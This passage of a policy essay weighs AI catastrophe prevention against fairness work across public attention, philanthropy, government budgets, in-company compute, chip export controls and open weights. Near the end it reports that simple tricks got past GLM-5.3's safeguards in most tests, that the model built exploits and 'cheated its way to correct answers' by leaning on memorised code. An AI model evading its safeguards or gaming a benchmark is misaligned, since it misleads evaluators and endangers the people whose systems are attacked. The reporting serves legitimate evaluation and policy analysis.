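| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Researchers who test dozens of hypotheses will find some effects by chance, so Hoes and Gilardi corrected for this. After the correction, only the first figure, an increase, was still statistically significant. The fall of 0.42, the only sign of distraction, narrowly missed the threshold and didn't reappear in the larger third study. The experiments are good evidence against a strong distraction effect, though they can't exclude a small one.

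They also can't show how institutions set their agendas. A participant can rate both kinds of risk nine out of ten, but a parliamentary committee with one free afternoon has to choose between them. Reading five headlines once also differs from being exposed to years of news coverage and lobbying. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review published more than a year later, still listed agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulatory attention as open questions.

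There is little evidence on institutions, and most of it comes from 2023. Häggström describes a study in which Erich Grunewald compared several measures of attention and resources for AI ethics before and after that spring's open letters. The measures rose substantially over the rest of the year. This fits the idea that total attention and resources are growing, but ChatGPT was spreading at the same time and could have caused the rise by itself.

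Another argument is that talk of extinction indirectly increases present harms by making AI sound powerful, which attracts investment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the faster development that followed made more people worry about extinction.

The House of Lords warned that exaggerated fears about human existence must not divert policymakers from immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The near-term security risks it named were cyber attacks, child sexual exploitation material, terrorist content and disinformation. Policymakers could work on all of these without discussing biased hospital software, so paying less attention to extinction doesn't guarantee more attention to fairness.

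A proper test would compare legislatures that heard many warnings of extinction with similar ones that heard few, counting the hearings, amendments and staff hours each devoted to discrimination or labour. Without such a study, nobody can say whether legislators behave like the participants in the experiments.

Campaigners against catastrophe also have a reason to talk about present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They say campaigns built on existential risk have not mobilised the public for long. One of the researchers works at the Centre for Future Generations, which had proposed banning the open release of large models. If campaigners adopt these messages, they will give more publicity to some everyday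 harms, though perhaps not to those that fall on the poorest people.

### Philanthropic money

Donations for AI safety have grown fast. The largest donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its commitments to AI safety and security at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. Coefficient Giving committed as much in August 2026 alone as in all of 2025.

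Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders, including Coefficient. Their expected giving for 2026 adds up to about $1.85 billion, more than three times the roughly $570 million listed for 2025. Many of these figures are best guesses, and the bulletin counts some money twice because funders give through one another.

Money for the equity agenda is harder to add up, since much of it goes to unions and civil rights groups that also do other work. The biggest dedicated American effort is Humanity AI, which ten foundations launched in 2025. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI commits $500 million to build a people-centered future for AI* describes a five-year programme on democracy, education, culture, labour and security. The foundations may fund most of this work through their own grants, so they might have spent some of the $500 million on similar work anyway.

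Humanity AI also has a shared fund. According to Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, the first $8 million went to 12 organisations, including $500,000 each for the AI Now Institute and DAIR. In September, Humanity AI opened applications for another $10 million for community-led American projects (Humanity AI, 2026).

Current AI, which began at the Paris summit in February 2025, funds open and public-interest AI. Fortune's *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation* (2025) lists the French government, Google, Salesforce and the philanthropy of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, among Current AI's backers. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *New partnership to promote public interest AI*, Current AI's aims include global equity, and it will widen access to local data on subjects such as health care.

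| Source of money | Main purpose | Amount | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety and security | Preventing catastrophe | Over $1 billion expected in 2026 | Over $1 billion |
| The other 12 funders in Manifund's bulletin | Preventing catastrophe | About $850 million expected in 2026 | About $850 million |
| Humanity AI | Public voice, work, education, rights | $500 million over five years | $100 million |
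| Current AI | Open and public-interest AI | $400 million at launch; goal of $2.5 billion over five years | $80 million, or $500 million if it meets its goal |

The $80 million annual figure holds only if Current AI spreads its starting money over five years. Even so, the funding gap between the two agendas is wide. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new research organisation called Resolution, is 20 times the first $8 million from Humanity AI's shared fund.

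A wide funding gap between the two agendas doesn't prove that one crowds out the other, because Coefficient would probably not have given its AI safety money to the AI Now Institute instead. Coefficient's other main causes are global health and farm animals, so its AI safety spending is more likely to reduce funding for malaria nets than for campaigns against biased software, if it reduces funding for anything. Changes in Coefficient's global health budget are therefore more relevant to someone who cares most about the world's poorest people.

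That budget grew too. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) announced a $1 billion gift from Coefficient to GiveWell, which directs donations to programmes that save and improve lives cost-effectively. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* (2026) reports that Coefficient had previously promised $175 million for the year, and that both organisations now require a grant to do less good per dollar. GiveWell lowered its minimum from eight times its benchmark to six, and Coefficient halved its own. If safety grants were using up the money, one would expect donors to raise their standards, because they would have to turn down more good projects.

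In the long run, AI safety does compete with GiveWell for money, since the $1 billion for safety could have gone to GiveWell instead. But Coefficient says that staff time is the main limit on its work, and *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* warns that having one fewer grantmaker usually leaves millions of dollars sitting in an account. Cutting safety grants this year would therefore leave some money unspent for a while, and the donors would then have to choose again between safety and the poor.

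The total may soon be much larger. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports an estimate that stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new charitable assets. Donors who spent a tenth of that each year would give away about $37 billion, roughly 20 times the total in Manifund's bulletin. Much of the money would belong to people who made their fortunes at AI companies. They may give generously to safety research and to the world's poor, but few are likely to fund campaigns against their former employers.

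### Donors who could move money

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has the most freedom to choose between the goals. It plans to invest at least $1 billion over a year in curing diseases, jobs and economic effects, community programmes, and what it calls AI resilience, which includes model safety and defences against biological and cyber attacks. Manifund estimates that the resilience work will receive $250 million in 2026. The foundation has awarded $50 million to community organisations and committed another $50 million for 2026, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026). Extra money for one of these programmes could easily come from another's budget.

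Some donors already fund both agendas. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gives mostly to reduce existential risk, but $8 million of the $63 million in its 2026 round went to a "Fairness" track. Coefficient invited proposals worth $10 million to $30 million for improving health and incomes in a world that AI may transform, according to fundsforNGOs' *RFPs* (2026). The MacArthur Foundation and the Omidyar Network support both Humanity AI and Current AI, and could pay for safety testing under Humanity AI's security heading.

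Building AI capacity in poorer countries attracts little dedicated money. The Rockefeller Foundation and the OpenAI Foundation announced a $50 million programme in October 2026 to help cities around the world improve public services with AI. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) offers about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI safe. This would give more countries a say, but most "middle powers" are not poor. Neither programme replaces the global fund that the UN's advisory body proposed. The shortage seems to reflect general neglect by donors more than competition from AI safety, because no large fund for this purpose existed before donations to AI safety grew rapidly.

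### Government budgets and staff

A government budget is closer to a fixed total. DSIT, the UK's science and technology department, plans to give the AI Security Institute £66 million in 2025/26 and then £60 million a year through 2029/30. The institute studies advanced AI and develops ways to reduce its risks. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the £240 million for the last four years is part of £2 billion for the government's AI plan. That plan also funds a twentyfold expansion of public compute for research and provides up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit.

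So the institute does compete for money with public compute, a common demand of the equity agenda. But closing the institute would free only enough to increase spending on the rest of the plan by about 14%. The institute's budget is also flat, so it will shrink with inflation and can't be drawing more money away from other work each year.

Skilled staff may be scarcer than money. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that government AI safety institutes have struggled to keep staff. An engineer who can test whether a model helps people make pathogens could probably learn to test whether it treats job applicants unfairly, so a regulator with few engineers has to decide which test to do first.

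Berger also expects regulators to hire experts trained at donor-funded organisations. This could give governments more engineers, which would help both agendas. But experts trained with safety money will probably look first for the dangers they trained on, unless their new employers tell them to do otherwise.

### Chips inside an AI company

Competition is most direct inside a company, because two teams can't use the same chip at the same time. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that initially uses 45% of its compute to serve customers, 50% for capability research (making models stronger) and 5% for safety research. The company takes 18 months to go from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts, and its total compute doubles every six months.

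In the model, catastrophe means a permanent loss of human control. Part of the danger builds up each month a risky model is in use, and part comes from each step to a stronger model. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces all later danger. Half of this learning needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of safety research's share of compute, so quadrupling that share from 5% to 20% makes learning only 50% faster.

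A regulator then moves compute from customers to safety, but may not reduce the value of customers' services by more than 11.5% over those 18 months. That value is also assumed to be proportional to the square root of customers' compute, because they give up their least valuable uses first. Cutting their share of the compute from 45% to a constant 35.2% takes away 22% of their compute but only about 11.5% of the value. Safety's share rises to 14.8%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%.

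Taking the compute early works better because knowledge gained at the start protects against everything that follows, and customers lose less when compute is scarce and models are weaker. In the best plan of this kind that Gan tested, safety's share of the compute starts above a third and gradually returns to 5%. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower.

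Both results come from nearly the same proportional reduction in danger. Gan adds up the danger over the whole period into one number, *H*, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). Early safety work lowers *H* from 1.39 to 0.71 in the first case and from 0.29 to 0.15 in the second, a reduction of slightly less than half in both. The model predicts that reduction, but the 75% and 25% are assumptions.

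The reduction depends heavily on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Gan sets this productivity so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Both percentages come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, but Gan chose to treat the 40% as the effect of a pause. The model also assumes that the danger ends once AI outperforms the top experts. In a test where the danger continued, a fixed plan with the same limit on customers' losses left the chance of catastrophe above 99%. The figures are therefore useful for comparing plans, but not as forecasts.

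### Which customers would lose service

Gan's model combines all customers into a single index, so it can't show which customers would get less compute. That determines whether extra safety work conflicts with fair access. If free users took up a fifth of the compute that serves customers, a company could make almost all of the steady cut by ending free access, and would lose no direct revenue. Most of the burden of the added safety would then fall on people who can't afford a subscription. A company could instead slow the service for everyone, or a regulator could protect schools, clinics and free users and make large business customers wait.

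The early plan is harder on customers at first. Half the compute still goes to capability research and more than a third to safety, so customers start with less than 17% instead of 45%. They don't get their full share back until the company is halfway to its final level of capability, which takes about 15 of the 18 months because progress is fastest at the end. Customers' service would still improve because total compute keeps growing, but a clinic that depends on it could be in trouble in the first months.

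The compute could also come from capability research. Customers would keep their share but wait longer for better models, and for the chips that the company could give them once that research was finished. With the starting shares above, and if customers could use those chips at once, Gan finds that customers lose less when the compute comes from their own share. They lose less when it comes from capability research if that research uses more than about 64% of the total. In the first half of 2026, at least 73% of Anthropic's spending on compute went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan concludes that such a company should take the compute from research. This is plausible but not certain, since the 73% includes free users and some safety work.

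If Gan is right, customers and safety researchers share an interest in slowing capability research. Gan also cites a 2024 proposal by Bengio and colleagues that at least a third of AI research and development budgets should go to safety and ethical use. Such a rule would fund some of both agendas' work at the expense of capability research, though their supporters would still have to agree on how to divide the money.

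### Where the competition is real

The crowding-out claim is weakest for public concern, since the experiments found no consistent sign that fear of extinction makes people care less about present harms. The claim remains untested for legislators. Safety donors have far more money than groups working on fair AI, but there is little evidence that safety funding has reduced funding for those groups, and the largest donor has also increased its giving to the poor. The two agendas do compete for government budgets and technical staff, although the British figures suggest that safety takes a small part of the money. They compete most clearly for compute, but companies can avoid reducing customers' access by taking the chips for safety work from capability research instead. A regulator who wants both safety and fair access would have to say which users to protect.

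## Who gets computing power

Countries compete for chips, just as teams inside a company do. Governments that worry about catastrophe want to keep the largest collections of chips away from reckless or hostile users, while governments that worry about being left behind want chips of their own. Both try to govern AI through compute for the same practical reasons.

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, gave the argument its standard form. A developer needs data, algorithms and compute to build a model. People can copy data, algorithms and finished models almost for free, so governments struggle to control them. Compute comes from physical chips, which are easier to govern for four reasons:

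- Regulators can detect large-scale use, because it takes thousands of chips in a data centre that consumes a lot of electricity.
- The owner of a chip can stop other people from using it.
- Anyone can count chips and measure their speed.
- A few companies dominate key steps of production, such as chip design and the machines that print the circuits.

A government that tracks and controls computing power can see who is able to train large models, influence who gains that ability, and cut off people who break the rules. Sastry and colleagues discuss policies including an international chip registry, physical limits on linking chips together, and redistributing AI development across countries. They disagree among themselves about which are desirable, and they warn that careless controls could invade privacy and centralise power. They recommend leaving small-scale computing alone, so how far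 the controls reach depends on what counts as small.

### How unevenly compute is spread

The best country-level data come from *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025), a census of nine cloud companies with about 70% of the global market. Cloud companies rent out computing power over the internet. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that these companies had 225 cloud regions, or clusters of large linked data centres, of which 132 had AI chips. Those 132 were in only 33 countries. The United States had 26 of them, China 22 and the EU 27. Nine of the 33 countries had only chips suited to running finished models, and the other 24 had chips suited to training.

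South Africa was the only African country with an AI cloud region, and Brazil the only one in South America. The census doesn't measure Africa's share of the world's compute, because it counts small and huge regions equally. It also leaves out the private clusters where leading companies train their models, so it probably understates the American lead. But it also misses small local providers, which may matter more in poorer countries.

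Fabro Steibel, who directs the research institute ITS Rio, told a UN forum that Brazil has 1% of the world's data centres but only an estimated 0.2% of its computing power, according to the transcript of IGF's *Bridging the Compute Divide* (2025). About 2.6% of the world's people live in Brazil, so by that estimate it has roughly a thirteenth of the computing power it would have if the total were divided equally per person.

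*Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes a common way of grouping countries by computing power. The "Compute North" can develop AI, the "Compute South" can mostly only run it, and the "Compute Desert" has no meaningful AI compute. But someone in the Compute Desert can rent chips abroad. Steibel said that Brazil needs access to compute but doesn't necessarily need to own it.

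A country has more control over computing power it owns than over foreign-owned computing power on its territory. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu ask three questions about each country: how much AI compute is on its territory, who owns the data centres, and who supplies the chips. An American company's data centre in São Paulo, filled with chips from the American firm Nvidia, counts as Brazilian only on the first question. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries have data centres at home that domestic companies run. The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act tries to increase this kind of control. According to Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying*, the act sets four tiers of European ownership and localisation to restrict the use of foreign providers for sensitive work.

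### Three ways to restrict it

Compute thresholds are the mildest of the main restrictions because they don't take chips away from anyone. To see whether a threshold applies, a developer multiplies the number of chips by their speed and the planned training time. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used 10^26. *What role can compute play in AI governance*, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, describes the thresholds as a filter that picks out models for more testing.

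Customer checks are possible because many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which know who is paying, how many chips they use and for how long. Governments can require these companies to verify customers' identities, as banks do. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) describes an example from that year's US rules. To avoid helping a customer break the law, a cloud company was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the trained model, and to apply for a licence if one was needed. But a determined customer can lie, or split the work among several providers that don't compare records.

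Export controls limit who may receive advanced chips. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted sales of these chips to China, and it later extended the restrictions to other countries. The controls are broad enough to affect buyers who would never come near a training threshold.

The export controls also had a large gap, which was that they didn't cover rented computing power. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces the gap to a 2009 opinion that renting it out was not an export. US officials confirmed this view in 2014. A Chinese company that couldn't buy a restricted chip could therefore rent the same chip in a Malaysian data centre.

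### The AI Diffusion rule

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published a plan for deciding how many advanced chips each country could get. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, wrote it. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to export such chips to any country, then made exceptions that depended on the destination:

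| Destination | Terms |
|---|---|
| 18 partners, including Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and ten EU members | Most local companies could buy without a licence if they certified that they met certain conditions |
| Most other countries | Small orders needed only a notice; larger ones counted against a national allocation for 2025 to 2027 |
| Countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and Macau | The earlier strict controls stayed in force |

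ST&R's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that, for the middle group, officials would presume approval until a country had used up its allocation and then refuse further licences. Each country's allocation was equivalent to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Orders of up to about 1,700 such chips per buyer per year counted as small. Companies that met strict security standards could apply for "validated" status, which would let them buy far more.

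The bureau defended the rule with arguments about both catastrophic risk and fair distribution. It warned that advanced models could help people make weapons of mass destruction, and said that spreading the technology in stages would leave time to understand each generation of models and develop safeguards. It also cited AI's possible benefits for health, education and the UN's development goals. Countries in the middle group could still develop models less advanced than the frontier, and the rule put no new limits on using even the strongest models over the internet.

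The partner list included no country in Africa or Latin America, and it put Poland and Portugal in the same group as Kenya. Kenya probably would not have reached its limit of 50,000 chips, because few poor countries can buy or power that many. The limits would mostly have affected richer countries in the group, such as the United Arab Emirates, and large ones such as India. The rule's main drawback for the poorest countries was that it let the US government decide how much AI they could eventually build.

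The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, 48 hours before companies had to comply, and called its requirements burdensome, according to Kharon, a research firm. Nvidia had argued that the rule would manipulate markets and weaken American leadership. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reports that officials promised a replacement "in the future". Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, written after a further change in January 2026, notes that the old rule had still not been formally repealed.

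That further change loosened security controls on China by letting officials consider, case by case, licences to sell it chips at about the level of Nvidia's H200. The notice in the Federal Register required sellers to certify that these exports wouldn't delay orders from American customers.

### What replaced it in November 2026

The replacement took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it formally removes most of the Diffusion rule, including the controls on model weights. It also restores licence requirements for a list of countries that predates the Diffusion rule, and adds Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to that list.

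It also narrows the gap for rented chips. A seller now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, in any country, that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or an embargoed country. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's peak speed by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. Data centres that already exceed it have 90 days to get a licence.

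The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get around existing restrictions. It mentions national security and the worldwide adoption of American technology, but not the development goals that the bureau cited in 2025.

Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the stated reason for adding the five countries is a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips will end up elsewhere. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) criticises the rule for never explaining why Brazil is on the list. It suggests the reason may be a project in the port of Pecém, where TikTok, whose parent company ByteDance is Chinese, has planned a large data centre.

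Morrison Foerster also describes an exclusion for qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States. An American cloud company can therefore keep adding chips in Brazil without a licence, as long as the exporter reports the sales, while a Brazilian university or cloud company has to apply for one. The exclusion may make diversion to China less likely, but it also favours foreign ownership of the only AI cloud regions the census found in South America.

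The new rule is looser than the 2025 Diffusion rule for most countries, since it sets no national allocations, but it appears to be stricter for small buyers in the five added countries. If the Diffusion rule had come into force, a Brazilian university that wanted 1,000 H100s would have needed only to notify the bureau. Under the new rule, it seems to need a licence.

### Ways to spread compute more widely

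Public compute programmes try to provide computing power to people who can't afford commercial prices. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, cites the US National AI Research Resource and Europe's EuroHPC supercomputer programme, which both pool publicly funded capacity. Researchers typically apply for time on the machines, so a small university can run a project without owning the hardware. The BigScience collaboration used a public grant of supercomputer time to train a large, openly licensed language model in 2022. California plans a public cloud called CalCompute.

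The EU has built on EuroHPC with "AI factories", which combine supercomputers with technical support for start-ups and small companies. It had selected 19 by October 2025. India subsidises access instead of building one national machine. Private companies supply the chips, and the government pays part of the bill for approved users. By late 2025 the programme had more than 38,000 chips, at an average price of about 65 rupees, or less than a dollar, per chip-hour. The subsidy reaches users quickly, but most of the chips still come from American companies.

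Smaller countries may need to share computing infrastructure. Elena Estavillo Flores, a former Mexican telecoms regulator, told the IGF panel that Latin American governments can't afford the necessary investment individually, which makes regional infrastructure attractive. Even together, they would probably need private money. Countries can also share a machine on another continent. Brazil, for example, has a supercomputing partnership with Spain.

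Steibel proposed a larger version modelled on Gavi, the alliance that pools demand for vaccines and buys them for poorer countries. One group would raise and account for the money, another would choose the equipment, and a third would decide who uses it. Buying together could get members better prices and more attention from suppliers, but it wouldn't create more chips. Gavi ran into this limit during the COVID-19 pandemic, when rich countries bought most of the early vaccine doses before its joint programme could. Chips also need power, cooling and engineers for years after the purchase.

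Ivy Lau-Schindewolf of OpenAI questioned the focus on unequal access. She said that even OpenAI had underestimated how many chips it would need, and that everyone needs more. This is true, but sellers can choose their customers in a shortage, and few governments can compete with OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate data-centre project. Alisson O'Beirne, a Canadian official, argued that the market won't close the gap, because providers build where demand is already high and other countries fall further behind. Lau-Schindewolf also reported that governments often ask OpenAI how many chips they need. A country that doesn't know should probably start with a small pool of chips and see who uses it.

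### What 1,000 chips can train

Suppose several countries share a pool of 1,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations per second. That is about 40% of the peak speed of an H100, a realistic rate for training. In 90 days the pool would perform

1,000 × (4 × 10^14) × (90 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

That is about ten times the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020, but only a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of 10^26. If the pool did nothing but train a single model, it would reach the main limits after these times:

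| Limit | FLOP | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| The global cap that Miotti and Wasil proposed in 2023 | 10^24 | 29 days |
| EU threshold | 10^25 | 289 days |
| Threshold in the 2023 US order | 10^26 | Almost 8 years |

In practice, many users would share the chips. If 50 teams had 20 chips each, every team would get about 6 × 10^22 FLOP in 90 days, less than a hundredth of the EU threshold. A single project would need about 32,000 chips to reach 10^26 FLOP in the same time.

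Sharing on this scale therefore doesn't conflict with the thresholds, and a government could fund such a pool while strictly regulating frontier training. It would conflict with a cap as low as Miotti and Wasil's, because the pool would have to limit the size of its jobs. The limit wouldn't affect the 50 teams, but it could stop a region from training one good model in its own languages.

Export controls are a more immediate obstacle. A pool in Jakarta might need a US licence for its chips even if it never trained a model above 10^23 FLOP. It would also exceed the new limit on remote access if Chinese companies rented more than about 760 of its H100s. That many chips would take just over a year to perform 10^25 FLOP, so the limit on renting is much tighter than the training thresholds.

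### Where conflict remains

A pool that is too small to train a frontier model can still run a strong one. To produce a token, which is a word or part of one, a model performs about two operations for each parameter it uses. A model that uses 40 billion parameters at a time needs about 8 × 10^10 operations per token. Chips are usually less efficient at running models than at training them. If they run at a tenth of the earlier speed, the pool could produce 500,000 tokens per second, enough for 10,000 copies of the model at 50 tokens per second each.

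Ten thousand copies of a capable open-weight model could help a health ministry answer patients' questions or help a criminal group attack hospitals. A training threshold can't distinguish between these uses, because neither involves training a model. However, criminals can already rent or steal computing power elsewhere, so a public pool probably adds little risk if its managers know their users and can stop suspicious jobs. Those checks protect everyone and place little burden on honest users, provided the managers don't also use them to find the government's critics.

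Falling training costs are a bigger problem for the thresholds. Sastry and colleagues list progress in algorithms and hardware among the limits of governing AI through compute, along with specialised models that are dangerous but need little compute. Suppose better methods divided the compute needed for a given ability by three every year. A model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP in three years, and the 1,000-chip pool could train it in 107 days.

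Regulators could lower the thresholds to keep up, as CFG proposed. But if they cut the EU threshold at the same rate, the pool would reach it in 11 days, and universities would face rules meant for the largest companies. If regulators left the thresholds alone, more developers over time could train today's frontier models without special duties. By then, defenders would have had three years to prepare for models of that strength, which was part of the bureau's case for a staged spread. Whether three years is enough depends on how much of it governments spend securing hospitals and power grids.

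The two goals conflict most sharply over countries that want to train their own frontier models. The EU plans "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. At the speed in the example, one gigafactory could perform 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. Such a project might end Europe's dependence on American companies, but it would also add another lab that could underestimate the danger of its own model and release it too early. Changing the threshold would not remove this conflict, because the purpose of the project is to train frontier models.

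*Programmable Sovereignty* suggests that countries outside the United States and China compromise by pooling enough compute to fall back on if a foreign supplier cuts them off, without trying to build everything themselves. It argues that rules are weak when the company or government that controls the compute can ignore them. A fallback for hospitals and public services could run existing models, so it would need far fewer chips than a frontier project, but it would be less useful to a government that wants a say in how the strongest models develop.

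### One body to monitor and allocate

Some proposals would have one international body work on both catastrophic risk and the fair distribution of compute. *Enhancing Global AI Governance through Compute Resource Management*, by the think tank CFG, asks the G7 countries to back an International Compute Governance Consortium, open to every country and run jointly by its members. Owners of large clusters would verify their users' identities and report to a global registry where each cluster is, its capacity, who uses it and for what. The consortium would set thresholds for high-risk training and study how the distribution of compute affects poorer regions. It could later lead to a body that controls access to compute.

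Distributing computing power fairly and guarding against catastrophic risk require much of the same information. A registry that reveals a secret cluster of 50,000 chips also shows which regions have none. A single body responsible for both goals could offer chips to countries that accept inspections, which would give poorer countries a reason to join. It could also respond to a minor violation by reducing a member's share of chips instead of expelling the member. Garrido-Merchán notes that the economist Elinor Ostrom found such graduated penalties in communities that had managed shared fisheries and irrigation systems for generations.

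But Ostrom also found that the monitors in those communities were accountable to the users or were users themselves. A compute body would depend on the countries that make and own the chips, above all the United States, and they could press it to reward allies. Members would also have a reason to hide clusters from the registry if reporting them reduced their allocation. And a body that could decide who trains a frontier model would have enormous power, one of the dangers Sastry and colleagues warn about.

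The main alternative to an international body today is a single US agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security. It already collects information about chip buyers and decides which exports to allow, and under the Diffusion rule it would have set a quota for most of the world. Foreign governments can comment on its rules but not vote on them. An international body could be fairer, even if imperfect, but the United States would have to give up some control, and the 2026 rule gives little sign that it wants to.

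Allocating chips and monitoring them are also easier to separate than CFG's proposal implies. Monitoring is most useful for clusters of tens of thousands of chips, and most universities and small companies need far fewer. An alliance like the one Steibel proposed could allocate small pools using ordinary identity checks, while a separate body inspected the large clusters. The two bodies could share the registry without the inspectors deciding who gets chips. The alliance could also start first, because a pool of 1,000 chips doesn't need a global inspectorate, though in some countries it would still need a US government licence.

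## Whether the strongest models' weights should be open

A country with a thousand chips can't train a frontier model, but it can run one if a developer publishes the weights. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai (Zhipu AI) published the weights of GLM-5.3, which is unusually good at hacking. Anthropic warned a month later that the release had significantly increased what malicious hackers could do. Nvidia, the chip designer, had argued in July that open models make the world safer and less dependent on a few companies.

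### The dispute over GLM-5.3

Z.ai knew that GLM-5.3 could be dangerous. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company had trained it to find security flaws by letting it practise, and held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners examined it. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told the journalists Baptista and Chen that this was probably the first time a Chinese lab had publicly delayed a release for safety reasons. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then released the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and alter them.

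Anthropic's researchers compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that, without human help, both models could build complete exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break into a system. Simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. According to *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026), GLM-5.3 produced 50 working exploits in 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 56. If both models had the same number of attempts, a difference of six could easily be chance.

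Anthropic sells closed models, so a warning about a free competitor suits its business, but others have also found GLM-5.3 strong. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had already called it the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test in which the security firm Irregular gave the model 13 simulated multi-step attacks. GLM-5.3 refused none and completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. It still trails the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

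Irregular also found a reason to distrust some high scores. In a separate test, researchers planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. The model's memory of code from its training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs they examined. Remembering the original code can help a model notice what has changed, but it won't help much with a flaw that was there from the start. The same caution may apply to the model's score of 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark of known flaws.

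Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter that Microsoft, Meta and other companies also signed, bases its case on the history of open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. The letter predates GLM-5.3, so it doesn't address Anthropic's measurements. Fortune (2026) quotes the accompanying claim that open models strengthen cybersecurity and enable sovereignty. The comparison with software is only partly convincing, because programmers can read source code to find and correct mistakes, but nobody can yet read a model's weights that way.

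In an interview for Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made the better argument that withholding Mythos achieved little because open models were available anyway. This is roughly true over a year, but not over a few months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that recent open models matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months in most of 2025. GLM-5.3's weights came out less than five months after Mythos Preview, and the defenders in Project Glasswing used their head start to help find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

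Nvidia also has a commercial interest, because it sells chips to people who run open models. The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap* reports that the company plans to spend $26 billion on such models over five years, partly to keep developers on its hardware.

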